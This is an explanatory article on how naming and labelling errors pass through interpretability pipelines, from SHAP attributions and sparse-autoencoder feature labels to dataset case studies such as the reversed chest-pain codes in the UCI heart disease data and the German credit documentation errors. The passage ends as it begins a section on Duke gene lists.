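# How naming and provenance errors travel through interpretability pipelines into explanations

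## How a name reaches an explanation

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model produces its outputs. Most of its explanations combine a number with a name for what the number describes. A program computes the number from the model to measure, for example, how far a variable (a named column of a dataset, like age) moved a prediction, or how strongly a pattern inside the network was active. The name usually comes from outside the model. A person may have typed it into a dataset's documentation, a script may have built it from a file path, or a second AI model may have written it after looking at examples.

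A naming error is a name, label or code description that does not match what it stands for. A code is a stored number that represents a category, such as 4 for a type of chest pain. Even if the number beside a wrong name is correct, the explanation will still mislead readers. How this happens depends on the route the name took to the explanation, and most of the field uses one of two routes.

### From a data table to a written account

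Imagine a lender with a table of past loans, one row per applicant and one column per variable. Separate documentation describes each column and lists the codes: in the employment column, say, 1 means employed and 2 means self-employed. An analyst trains a model on the table to predict who will repay. The analyst then runs a feature attribution method, which divides a model's prediction among its input variables, and finally a person or a language model turns the result into a paragraph for the applicant or a regulator. (The phrase "feature attribution" keeps an older sense of the word "feature". In work on the insides of neural networks, a feature is a pattern or direction that researchers treat as a unit of meaning.)

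One such method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a team has won. SHAP starts from the average prediction, the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known. It then reveals the applicant's variables one at a time and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The order of revealing can change the size of the steps, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The average step for variable j is its SHAP value, φⱼ, and the values add up to the prediction:

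prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

For a linear model with independent inputs, φⱼ reduces to the variable's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

None of this arithmetic requires feature names. SHAP's documentation shows that the software stores the influences in one array and the names in a separate list, matched only by position. If the analyst supplies no list, the plots show numbered placeholders. The analyst can also supply readable text for the plots to show in place of stored codes, so that a reader sees "employed" where the model received a 1. A column can therefore be matched to the wrong name, or a code to the wrong word, without changing any of the influences.

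### From activations to a safety dashboard

The other route starts inside a neural network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers read them at a hook point, an exact place in the model given by layer and component. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a hook point in this software library passes its input through unchanged unless the user attaches a function that records or alters it. The user finds the hook point by a text string such as "blocks.5.hook_resid_post", which refers to the main stream of activations after block 5.

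Activations are hard to read directly, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite them as a few active features from a large set. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector f(x), most of whose entries are zero. A decoder multiplies f(x) by a matrix and adds a constant to get x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of the decoder matrix is a direction in the model's activation space, and those directions are the features. Training minimises

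‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction, the second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each one. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer, and the largest have about a million features. What comes out of training is a numbered list with no words in it. Feature 4,000 of one SAE has nothing to do with feature 4,000 of another.

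Feature labels come from automated labelling, in which a language model writes a short label for a feature from examples of text that activate it. In 2023, OpenAI tried this on neurons, using GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's scale.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar pipeline for SAE features. They ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed another model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the activating tokens marked, and asked it to write a label. A language model then scored the label. They put the cost of writing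 labels at $200 per million features, and at that price most labels will go into use before any person has read them. The choice of excerpts strongly affects the labels. When Paulo and colleagues used only the excerpts with the strongest activations, the labels were often clear but too narrow, and when they sampled evenly across the range of strengths, some labels were too vague to mean much.

The labels and the numbered features together make up a feature dictionary. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts many such dictionaries. Its page for feature 4691 of one GPT-2 Small dictionary gives the SAE's file path, the hook point (the stream entering block 7), the text dataset and two labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the first label, about technical documents such as "manuals, release notes, and files like READMEs". GPT-4o mini wrote the second, about references to instructions, documentation and guidelines.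 The labels are similar, but a search for "guidelines" would find only the second.

The last stage is what can be called a safety dashboard, meaning any display or report that shows labelled internal features to people judging a model's safety. Anthropic experimented with SAE features as practical tools in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and described the work in the model's system card, a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes how the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, also draws on SAE features to study what happens inside the model when it misbehaves.

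A newer technique includes the explanation's text in training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in text and a second to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training therefore penalizes descriptions that lose too much information, whereas an SAE's feature labels are never penalized this way. But the training objective does not require the words to mean what a reader takes them to mean, and the descriptions still contain false details. For example, a description of an activation from a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king who does not appear in the passage.

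### Four kinds of naming error

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) defines lineage as the record of a piece of data's sources, transformations and destinations. Provenance includes lineage and adds who created the data, under what authority, and whether it should be trusted. For the lender's income column, the lineage might show that a script copied it from the application system in March and rounded it to the nearest hundred. The provenance would also cover who asked applicants for the figure and what the question was. A complete lineage doesn't guarantee that a column's name is correct, because the name may have been wrong from the start.

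That is one of four ways for a name to go wrong. The examples are invented.

- Wrong at the source. Whoever wrote the lender's documentation put "self-employed" beside code 1 and "employed" beside code 2, the reverse of the application form. Every copy of the table inherits the mistake.
- Outdated after a change. The lender switches its income column from monthly to yearly figures, and the documentation still describes it as monthly income.
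- Attached to the wrong item. A script sorts the list of names alphabetically and leaves the columns in their old order. Every name on the list is a real one, and most of them now sit beside another variable's influence.
- A wrong description of the right item. A labelling model sees 40 excerpts about French wine and writes "wine". The feature is active on any text about France.

Hook point names can easily go out of date. In TransformerLens's older system, the activations after block 5 are named "blocks.5.hook_resid_post". In the current system they are named "blocks.5.hook_out", and the old name works only if the user turns on a compatibility mode. A failed lookup is harmless because somebody notices it, but it would be worse if an old name still resolved to something slightly different.

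A source error and a wrong description can look alike, since both attach the wrong words to the right object, but they need different checks. The lender's code list can be compared with its original, the application form. Nobody wrote down what feature 4691 was supposed to mean, so the only way to test its label is to see how the feature behaves.

### Why accuracy does not reveal them

Consider a credit model small enough to work by hand:

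score = 0.8 × income − 0.5 × debt

An applicant has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, in the lender's units. The score is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. If average income and average debt are both zero, as they are after a common kind of rescaling, the SHAP values are +1.6 for income and −0.5 for debt.

If someone swaps the two column headings and changes nothing else, the model still multiplies the first column by 0.8 and the second by −0.5, and the score is still 1.1. But the explanation now attributes +1.6 to debt and −0.5 to income. An applicant who relied on it would wrongly conclude that borrowing more and earning less would raise their score.

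Averages other than zero would not help. With an average income of 1.5 and an average debt of 1.2, the average score is 0.6, and the two SHAP values are +0.4 and +0.1. The average score and the two values still add up to 1.1, and swapping the headings still swaps the names attached to the values.

In general, an explanation of this type is a set of pairs, (name of j, influence of j), one for each variable j. Accuracy compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes, neither of which includes the variables' names. An analyst could therefore shuffle the names at random without changing any test score, any influence, or the sum of the influences. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP is the only method in its class with three desirable properties, and shuffling the names would preserve all three because they concern only the influences. Similarly, an SAE's training loss combines a reconstruction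 error and a count of active features, so swapping the labels of two features does not change it.

This also happens with real data. In *Typical Angina, Reversed*, Pattabhi (2026) corrected the category names of one variable in a well-known heart disease dataset, which reversed the medical interpretation of a logistic regression's predictions without changing the predictions themselves.

Swapping the data rather than the names does reduce accuracy. Suppose the lender trains its model properly but then, in daily use, swaps each applicant's income and debt when entering them. Our applicant's score becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.2. Over a few thousand applicants, the predictions get noticeably worse, and someone will probably look for the cause. The errors that last are those where the columns keep the same order in training and in use, and only their names are wrong.

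A loan officer might still catch the swapped headings, because they know that debt should not raise a credit score. That check depends on the reader having a firm expectation about the variable, and hardly anyone has one about the 4,691st direction in the middle of GPT-2.

The argument has one large exception, a model that reads the names as text. When someone gives a language model a few rows of a table with the column names and asks it to predict the next value, the names are part of the input. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested five language models on problems built from known formulas, such as the bending of a beam, where depth matters far more than width. The two inputs had equal values in every example shown to the models, so only the names distinguished them. When the researchers swapped the names, the predictions shifted towards the relationship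 the new names implied in 92.1% of 2,500 paired trials, and in 68.6% the relationship flipped outright.

For models like these, a naming error can measurably lower accuracy, at least when examples are scarce. Ma and colleagues also tested 20 real datasets with five examples per prompt. Correct column names raised the median R² (a standard measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) by 0.343 over prompts without names, while names shuffled onto the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04, so a wrong name would probably be hard to detect from accuracy. TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, also applies prior knowledge to new problems, but that knowledge does not depend on what the columns represent, so pretraining alone does not make a model sensitive to column names.

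### How small error rates add up

A name passes through several steps before it reaches a reader. In the lender's case there might be five: the documentation, the code list, the script that merges the files, the list of names that goes to SHAP, and the written account. Suppose each is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is then 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, so roughly one explanation in ten contains a naming error even though each step is quite reliable. With ten steps, the chance of no errors falls to about 82%.

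Naming errors are often related, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. The same faulty document may supply both the column names and the code list. One sorting mistake can misplace every name in a file. A labelling model's blind spot affects every label it writes.

Dependence between the links can only leave the 90% figure about where it is or improve it. The chance of a clean run would be exactly 90% if the five errors never coincided, and 98% if they always did. Dependence causes problems elsewhere, first in how the errors cluster. The GPT-2 dictionary that contains feature 4691 has 24,576 features. At a 2% error rate, independent mistakes would leave about 490 wrong labels scattered through it, and a reader who checked a hundred would probably find one or two. If the errors come from a single file shifting, the dictionary has thousands of wrong labels when the shift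 happens and none when it doesn't.

A second review is also less useful when both reviewers rely on the same evidence. Suppose each reviewer misses one naming error in ten. If they work from separate evidence, both will miss the same error about one time in a hundred. If both compare the names with the same faulty documentation, the second may catch nothing that the first missed, leaving the rate at one in ten.

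## Checking codes against the original study in the heart disease data

To catch a name that was wrong from the start, you have to compare it with a record that predates it. In November 2026 Pattabhi did this for the UCI heart disease data, patient records that students and researchers have used to practise machine learning for more than thirty years. The comparison showed that the documentation lists the codes for chest pain in reverse order.

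The data come from Cleveland, Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, California. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page lists 76 variables. Published experiments use 14 of them, mostly for the 303 patients from Cleveland. One of the 14 is the type of chest pain, stored as a code from 1 to 4. According to the documentation, 1 means typical angina, 2 atypical angina, 3 non-anginal pain and 4 asymptomatic.

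Angina is pain that occurs when the heart muscle is short of blood. *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (Dave, Naik and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition, which depends on three symptoms: discomfort behind the breastbone, onset with exertion or emotional stress, and relief with rest or nitroglycerine. Patients with all three have typical angina, those with two have atypical angina, those with one have non-anginal pain, and those with none are asymptomatic.

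The documentation's writer was unsure about several entries, noting "I believe this is 1 = yes" beside the smoking variable and guessing at spellings and units elsewhere. The writer was evidently working from someone else's notes and could not read all of them. The chest-pain codes have no such remark, and Pattabhi does not establish how they were reversed.

### A direction that contradicts cardiology

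In the documentation, chest pain code 1 means typical angina and code 4 means no symptoms. If these labels are correct, Cleveland patients with typical angina had coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, less often than patients without symptoms. The disease was present in 30.4% (7 of 23) of patients with code 1 and 72.9% (105 of 144) of those with code 4.

Cardiologists have expected the opposite since at least the 1970s, and newer evidence supports this. *Guiding Therapy by Coronary CT Angiography Improves Outcomes*, a study of 4,146 people with suspected heart trouble, reports that CT scans found coronary disease in 49.9% of those with non-anginal pain and 66.9% of those with possible angina.

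An expectation like this is a good reason to check the data, but it does not prove that a label is wrong, because the pattern depends on who is in the sample. *High incidence of newly diagnosed obstructive coronary artery disease* studied patients about to be treated for an irregular heart rhythm and found obstructive disease in 22.5% of those with chest pain and 20.7% of those without, a difference small enough to be chance. Doctors had referred the Cleveland patients for angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and a doctor might well refer someone without pain only when another test result was worrying. Referral could therefore explain the odd figures without any labelling error, and older records were needed to rule that out.

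### Evidence from 1986 and from the raw files

In 1986 Detrano and colleagues published a study of 303 patients referred for angiography at the Cleveland Clinic. Pattabhi first confirmed that these are the Cleveland patients in the UCI file. The 1986 paper reports 55 patients with disease in one vessel, 36 in two, 35 in three, and 13 with disease of the left main artery, and the file gives the same numbers.

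The paper also breaks the patients down by type of chest pain, sex and presence of disease, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 cells, each with a published percentage. The UCI file matches none of these cells with the documented labels and 15 with the labels in reverse order. The remaining cell is published as 27% of 34 patients, which is not a whole number of people (nine would be 26% and ten would be 29%), so the error is probably in the 1986 table. None of the other 23 ways to assign the four labels to the four codes matches more than nine cells, which rules out a swap of only the two end labels.

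Detrano and colleagues had also fitted a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of disease. They entered chest pain as a number from 1 for typical angina to 4 for no pain. Pattabhi fitted the same model to the UCI file, once with the codes as stored and once with each code subtracted from 5:

| | Constant | Age | Sex | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 1986 | −2.29 | 0.07 | −0.85 | −1.10 |
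| UCI file, codes as stored | −7.77 | 0.07 | −0.85 | +1.10 |
| UCI file, 5 minus the code | −2.29 | 0.07 | −0.85 | −1.10 |

The two refitted models make identical predictions. If k is the stored code, then

−2.29 − 1.10 × (5 − k) = −7.79 + 1.10 × k

which is the middle row apart from rounding. Only the published coefficient tells the two readings apart, because the 1986 paper states which end of its scale was which.

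With the corrected codes, a refit of the same paper's larger, seven-input model matches six slopes to two decimals and the seventh to within 0.01. The constant is off by 1.04, which is exactly the coefficient for the number of calcified vessels. This would happen if the 1986 study had entered that variable one unit higher than the UCI file does. The shift misleads nobody, but it shows how precisely a refit can locate a change in the codes.

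The 1986 paper covers only Cleveland, so the other three sites needed separate evidence. Their raw files record the three symptoms of angina as separate variables, which the UCI documentation lists a few lines above the chest-pain codes. Pattabhi counted them, among patients with all three on record:

| Site | Code 4 ("asymptomatic"): patients with all three symptoms | Code 1 ("typical angina"): patients with none |
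|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 118 of 123 | 10 of 11 |
| Switzerland | 91 of 98 | 4 of 4 |
| Long Beach | 126 of 131 | 8 of 8 |

The middle codes fit too. At Budapest and Long Beach, most patients with code 3 have two of the symptoms and most with code 2 have one. We can't count symptoms for Cleveland because those variables are missing from all 282 raw records that Pattabhi's program could read, and a warning in the archive says the file is corrupt. The evidence for Cleveland therefore comes only from the 1986 paper, but the match in 15 of 16 cells and the reproduced regression are hard to explain any other way.

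The correct label for stored code k is the documented label for 5 − k. Code 4 is therefore typical angina, 3 is atypical angina, 2 is non-anginal pain and 1 is asymptomatic. The stored values can stay as they are.

### How the labels spread

The error is at least as old as March 1990, when Gennari (1990) made a version of the Cleveland data that replaced many of the codes with words. The first patient in it is a 63-year-old man with a blood pressure of 145 and a cholesterol of 233. His stored chest pain code is 1, which means no chest pain on the corrected reading, but Gennari's file lists "angina". JNTUH's *Heart Disease uci*, a programming notebook, loads a later copy that lists the same patient with "typical angina".

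| Copy | His chest pain | His outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UCI file | 1, documented as typical angina | 0, no disease |
| Gennari's file | "angina" | healthy |
| Copy in the JNTUH notebook | "typical angina" | 0, no disease |
| Kaggle copy by D. Lapp | 3, with no label | 1, because this copy reverses the outcome |

(Gennari's header also describes the blood-sugar variable as "< 120", where the UCI documentation has "> 120". One of them must be backwards, and it is probably Gennari's, which would give most of the patients high blood sugar.)

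Pattabhi downloaded the widely used copies and matched their rows to the UCI files. OpenML, a dataset-sharing site, uses the documented labels. So does PMLB, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks, which subtracts 1 from each code and then documents 0 as typical angina. On Kaggle, a data-sharing and modeling competition site, two popular copies with about 400,000 downloads between them write out the wrong labels as words. The UCI page has had 1.26 million views. Other archives repeat the list of codes word for word, including mldata (2007) and MaRDI's *Heart c*, a record for the OpenML version.

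Another benchmark, Statlog (Heart), consists of 270 of the Cleveland patients with the same chest-pain codes. The DataHub description lists only "chest pain type (4 values)" without naming the values, so anyone who wants the names would naturally look in the UCI documentation.

Lapp's copy is a stranger case. It is the most downloaded of those Pattabhi checked, with 386,000 downloads, and its 1,025 rows contain only 302 different patients. It swaps the end codes, so that 0 stands for UCI's code 4 and 3 for UCI's code 1, and leaves the middle ones in order. It gives no labels. It also reverses the outcome, so that 1 means no disease. What an analyst concludes from it depends on two separate choices:

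| How the analyst reads code 0 | Outcome left reversed | Outcome put right |
|---|---|---|
| As typical angina, which it is | Typical angina seems to lower risk | Typical angina raises risk |
| As asymptomatic, UCI's label for its code 4 | Having no pain seems to lower risk | Having no pain seems to raise risk |

The conclusion at the bottom left sounds right, but it rests on two mistakes that cancel each other out. An analyst who starts there and notices and corrects only the reversed outcome will reach a wrong conclusion, and may well trust it more because they cleaned the data. Something similar happened in a 2026 paper cited by Pattabhi, in which Ogu and colleagues reported both the reversed outcome and the changed codes in a popular Kaggle copy, but treated the UCI documentation as correct.

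### What published papers made of it

Pattabhi then measured how often the reversed labels had reached published explanations. A Google Scholar search for papers from 2010 onwards with the terms "chest pain", "asymptomatic", "Cleveland", "heart disease" and "SHAP" gave 269 records, of which 230 remained after Pattabhi removed duplicates and papers on other topics. Pattabhi drew 150 of these at random and could read 124. A paper counted only if it stated, based on its own data or model, whether a named type of chest pain was linked to higher or lower risk. A chart that ranked chest pain as important without showing which type raised the risk did not count.

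Of the 124 papers, 32 stated a direction. In 25 of those (78%, 95% interval 61% to 89%), the direction contradicted the true meaning of the codes. Two of the 25 errors came from Kaggle copies with a reversed outcome, and one came from the paper's own mapping. The other 22 (69% of the 32, interval 51% to 82%) came from the documentation, although Pattabhi drew this distinction only after classifying the papers. Excluding hedged claims, claims about a single patient and other doubtful cases gives 18 of 27, or 67%.

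The remaining seven papers stated the correct direction, but mostly by accident. Three contradicted their own table of codes or their own data. Two seem to have used a copy in which the two errors cancel, and one was inconsistent about which code meant what. The seventh did not identify its copy, so there is no way to tell why it was correct. None of the 124 papers mentioned the reversal, including a 2026 audit of the same data for other faults.

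Nine of the 22 papers also gave medical reasons for the wrong direction. Dave and colleagues, for example, trained a model made of decision trees on a Kaggle copy with codes from 0 to 3, and used SHAP to explain its predictions for single patients. For one patient, a main reason for predicting heart disease was chest-pain code 3, which their own table defines as having none of the symptoms of angina. They remarked that this "may seem counterintuitive" and then explained that asymptomatic chest pain is "actually the most severe out of the four types". The patient's cholesterol was 307. Only one person in Gennari's file has that value, a 61-year-old woman whose row also records angina brought on by exercise. Angina during exercise does not strictly rule out the label "asymptomatic", but it was a reason to doubt it.

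Explanations of this kind sound reasonable because people can have heart disease without symptoms. In *Asymptomatic subjects with diabetes have a comparable risk of coronary artery disease*, a four-year community study, about 60% of the people who developed coronary disease had reported no chest pain at the start. But nearly 80% of all participants had reported none, so people without pain were less likely to develop the disease. Among participants without diabetes, those with chest pain had about 2.9 times the risk of those without it. Many people with heart disease have no symptoms, but it does not follow that having no symptoms raises the risk.

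In *Exploring the predictive factors of heart disease using rare association rule mining*, Darrab, Broneske and Saake (2024) searched 1,190 merged patient records for rules that link symptoms to disease. An unrestricted search gave 448,981 rules. They considered surprising rules the most informative, so they kept rare rules that conflicted with common ones, using common patterns in the same data as a substitute for existing knowledge. To illustrate what a rule looks like, they give one that links being male, "asymptomatic" and having high blood sugar to having heart disease. This kind of filter is unlikely to catch a reversed label, because the label also affects the common patterns that determine what counts as expected.

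The audit's reliability depends partly on who read the papers. Anthropic's Claude first classified them, and Pattabhi reviewed its classifications. About a week later, Pattabhi reclassified 52 papers, the 32 that stated a direction and 20 others, without consulting Claude's answers. An automated step supplied passages from the papers, and OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, checked the new classifications against the rules. Codex's first review changed the direction recorded for two papers.

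Two of the 52 papers remained behind paywalls. The two rounds classified 42 of the other 50 the same way, as stating a wrong direction, a right one or none. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. Seven of the eight disagreements were about whether a paper stated a direction at all. Where both rounds found a direction, they matched in 24 of 25 cases on whether it was wrong. The share of wrong directions barely changed, from 24 of 30 in the first round to 21 of 27 in the second. The second round found a direction in two of the 20 papers that Claude had classified as having none. If those 20 are typical of the 92 papers classified that way, the audit missed about nine papers it should have included.

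Pattabhi knew the overall results before starting the second round, and nobody outside the project has repeated the classification. The search terms are a larger limitation because they required the word "asymptomatic", which made papers that discuss the mislabelled category more likely to appear. The 78% is therefore probably higher than the rate in the wider literature, and it covers only papers that interpret the variable. The 25 mistaken papers are about 20% of the 124 that Pattabhi could read, though the true count may be higher because the first classification skipped claims that appeared only in figures.

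### What the reversal changes

Relabelling barely changes the accuracy of conventional models, as with the swapped headings in the lender's credit model. Pattabhi compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression scored 0.903 with chest pain as a single number and 0.911 with a separate yes-or-no column for each type, whichever labels Pattabhi used. AUC changed by at most 0.002 for two kinds of model built from decision trees. Some of their individual predictions shifted by as much as 0.15, because relabelling reorders the columns, which changes the random choices in training.

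In the logistic model with separate columns, the largest chest-pain coefficient, +0.48, is for the column headed "asymptomatic", and the column headed "typical angina" has −0.25. The corrected labels swap these two, so +0.48 is the coefficient for typical angina and −0.25 is the one for having no pain.

Language models that read the labels are another matter, as the experiments by Ma and colleagues on swapped names would suggest. Pattabhi described each Cleveland patient in words to three small open models from 2024, gave them no solved examples, and asked whether the patient had coronary artery disease. The short description had only age, sex and chest pain, and the full one had all 13 variables. The table gives the AUC for each:

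| Model and description | Documented labels | Corrected labels | Chest pain left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, short | 0.458 | 0.789 | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.542 | 0.779 | 0.626 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, short | 0.673 | 0.795 | 0.638 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 0.844 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.512 | 0.589 | 0.477 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, full | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.837 |

With the short description, the wrong labels lowered scores by 0.12 to 0.33, and Qwen and Llama did worse with them than with no information about chest pain. With the full description, scores fell slightly for Qwen and not at all for Phi. Llama's score fell more, but Llama did little better than guessing with either set of labels.

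The test has other weak points. With the short description, Qwen never gave any patient more than a 0.3% chance of disease, and Phi never went above 1.5%, so their AUC reflects how they ranked patients by very small probabilities. Their yes-or-no answer would have been "no" for every patient, whatever the labels. Pattabhi had set a threshold in advance for repeating the test on larger models, but the rule was ambiguous, and the results meet it on only one reading. Neither the larger test nor a planned replication on the Budapest patients took place. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong label can mislead a small model that has little other information, but how much a wrong label matters for a stronger model with a full patient record is still unknown.

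### A surprising rule that was really in the data

Other surprising directions occur even when variables are named correctly. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. The variable's name and the records were correct. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

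A hospital that followed the rule would have sent patients with asthma home. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided against the networks because they had surely learned the asthma rule and might have learned others that nobody could see. Logistic regression had learned it too, but anyone could find its weight for asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and it learned the same rule.

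Applying the fix for one of these cases to the other would do harm. The pneumonia model needs its weight for asthma set to zero or made positive, because the feature is named correctly. In the heart disease case, the model is right and the fix is to correct the name. If an analyst mistook the heart disease result for another asthma rule and flipped the sign of the coefficient for "asymptomatic", the model would give a low risk to the patients with typical angina, nearly three quarters of whom had the disease.

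One dataset can contain both kinds of surprise. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a heart rate of 0, and none has a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who recorded the data wrote 0 for any normal rate, so the 0 is a code rather than a measurement. In the heart disease data, one oddity remains after the correction. About 30% of the patients without chest pain had the disease, against 18% of those with non-anginal pain, and the order is the same at all four sites. The groups without pain are small, with between 4 and 23 patients each. Pattabhi suggests this pattern arose because doctors probably referred people without pain for angiography only when something else pointed to disease.

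A real effect of medical decisions is always a plausible explanation for unexpected risk patterns in hospital data. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* examines a pneumonia dataset from 1989 and reports that sudden jumps in risk, and drops in risk where it should rise, routinely point to effects of treatment.

### What to do about a surprising direction

An analyst can usually tell these cases apart, provided the checks come before the explanation. A sensible order, with the cheapest checks first, is:

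1. Tabulate the stored codes against the outcome, with no labels and no model. If the odd direction is already there, as it is for Cleveland, the attribution method did not create it.
2. Look at other variables whose direction is well known, such as age. If they all point the wrong way, suspect the coding of the outcome. If only one does, suspect that variable. This separates the reversed outcome in Lapp's copy from the reversed labels at UCI.
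3. Search the same rows for a second measurement of the same thing. At each of the four sites, between 51% and 71% of the patients with code 4 had angina during an exercise test, which is a lot for people without symptoms.
4. Find the earliest study of the data and reproduce a result that depends on the order of the codes, such as a signed coefficient or a table of percentages. With few categories it is worth trying every possible assignment of labels, to see whether only one fits.
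5. Give no weight to agreement among copies. OpenML and PMLB match the UCI documentation because their labels came from it.
6. Only then look for a real cause such as treatment or referral, and ask for evidence of that as well. In the pneumonia case, a record of who went to intensive care would provide it.

When the original study is lost or doesn't give enough detail, the analyst can report the code itself, for example "patients with code 4 had a higher risk", and add that the documentation labels this code asymptomatic but nobody has confirmed the label. This wording is clumsy, but it will still be true if the documentation turns out to be wrong.

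## Checking names after columns are copied, recoded or moved

Most tables are edited by several people before anyone trains a model on them. One person types up a list of codes, another pastes names next to measurements or sorts a column, and a third groups ages into bands. Comparing the codes with an older record, which exposed the reversed chest-pain labels, catches only some of the resulting errors. Others need a different check, and at least one well-known error cannot be repaired.

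### A reversed code and a lost variable

The German credit dataset describes 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. The 700 borrowers who made every payment on time count as good risks and the other 300 as bad risks, a much higher share of bad loans than the bank had. The usual task is to predict a borrower's class from 20 variables, such as savings, job and loan purpose.

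The German credit data became a standard test for research on fairness, which asks whether a model treats groups of people differently. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted 35 uses of it in 558 papers from 2014 to mid-2021. Only Adult, an extract from a US census survey (118 uses), and COMPAS, which covers reoffending in Florida (81), were used more often.

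In 2019 Ulrike Grömping published a report correcting the dataset's documentation, which had been on the UCI site since 1994 and gave several codes the wrong meaning. For example, the documentation swaps "yes" and "no" for the variable that records whether the borrower was a foreign worker. Fabris and colleagues point out that fewer than 5% of the borrowers would then appear to be German. Anyone who counts the two codes will see that this is very unlikely for a regional German bank, and swapping the labels back corrects the error. An explanation that uses the old labels will attribute to foreign workers an influence that belongs to the other borrowers.

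The other, worse mistake concerns a variable that combines sex and marital status. One of its codes covers both single men and women who were married, divorced or separated, but the 1994 documentation assigns every code to one sex. The bank's clerks presumably knew each person's sex, but the table has no other column for it, so nobody can now separate the men from the women in that code.

Reversed codes can be corrected by relabeling because each code still has one true meaning. When recoding merges two groups into one code, however, a new label cannot separate them, so an accurate label has to name both groups.

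To see what this does to a fairness test, take an invented model that approves 80% of men and 60% of women. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, describe a common measure called statistical parity, which here is the difference between the two approval rates:

0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20

Suppose half of the people labelled female are really single men, whom the model approves as often as other men. The approval rate for the group labelled female is then 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70, and the measured gap is 0.10, half the real one. If the model treated single men much worse than married men, the measured gap could be too large. A researcher who doesn't know the mixture can't tell whether the measured gap is too small or too large.

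### Which version recent work uses

UCI has offered a corrected version of the German credit dataset, called South German Credit, since 2019. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still use sex as a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which they test for unfair treatment. The experiments in the earliest of these papers may predate the correction. In a survey meant to help researchers choose data, Le Quy and colleagues also list sex as a protected attribute of German credit.

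The old labels were still in use in March 2026. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast (2026) wanted to measure how well a bank's record of an applicant matches the applicant's own account. They had no real accounts, so they used six language models to write 30 loan application letters from each of the 1,000 German credit records. They cite Grömping's report only for its notes on data quality and its list of software packages that include the dataset. They chose the data partly for its "clear encoding", and the example record they print has the 1994 labels.

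That record describes a 21-year-old as "female:divorced/separated/married" and as a foreign worker. With the correct codes, the applicant was not a foreign worker, and at 21 could easily have been a single man. In one model's letter, the applicant has overdrawn an account to pay for a language course, a detail that may well come from the foreign-worker label. Elstner and Potthast score each letter by how much it adds to the record. Their score is unlikely to expose a wrong label, because the model that wrote the letter was given the same label.

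R packages contain different versions of the German credit data. According to R Documentation's *german {rchallenge}*, that package's copy follows Grömping's corrections, and the help page *South German Credit Data* describes another corrected copy. A third package also cites Grömping, but R Documentation's *german {gamclass}* lists only bare codes, such as A91 to A94 for sex and marital status. A user who looks up those codes may get the wrong meanings, depending on which documentation they find. Two of these packages call their table "german", so the name does not identify the version. If nearly everyone in the table is labelled a foreign worker, the labels are the old ones.

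### Gene lists one row off

Names can also become misaligned with the rows they describe. This happened at Duke University, where cancer researchers were using the names to explain why a drug would work.

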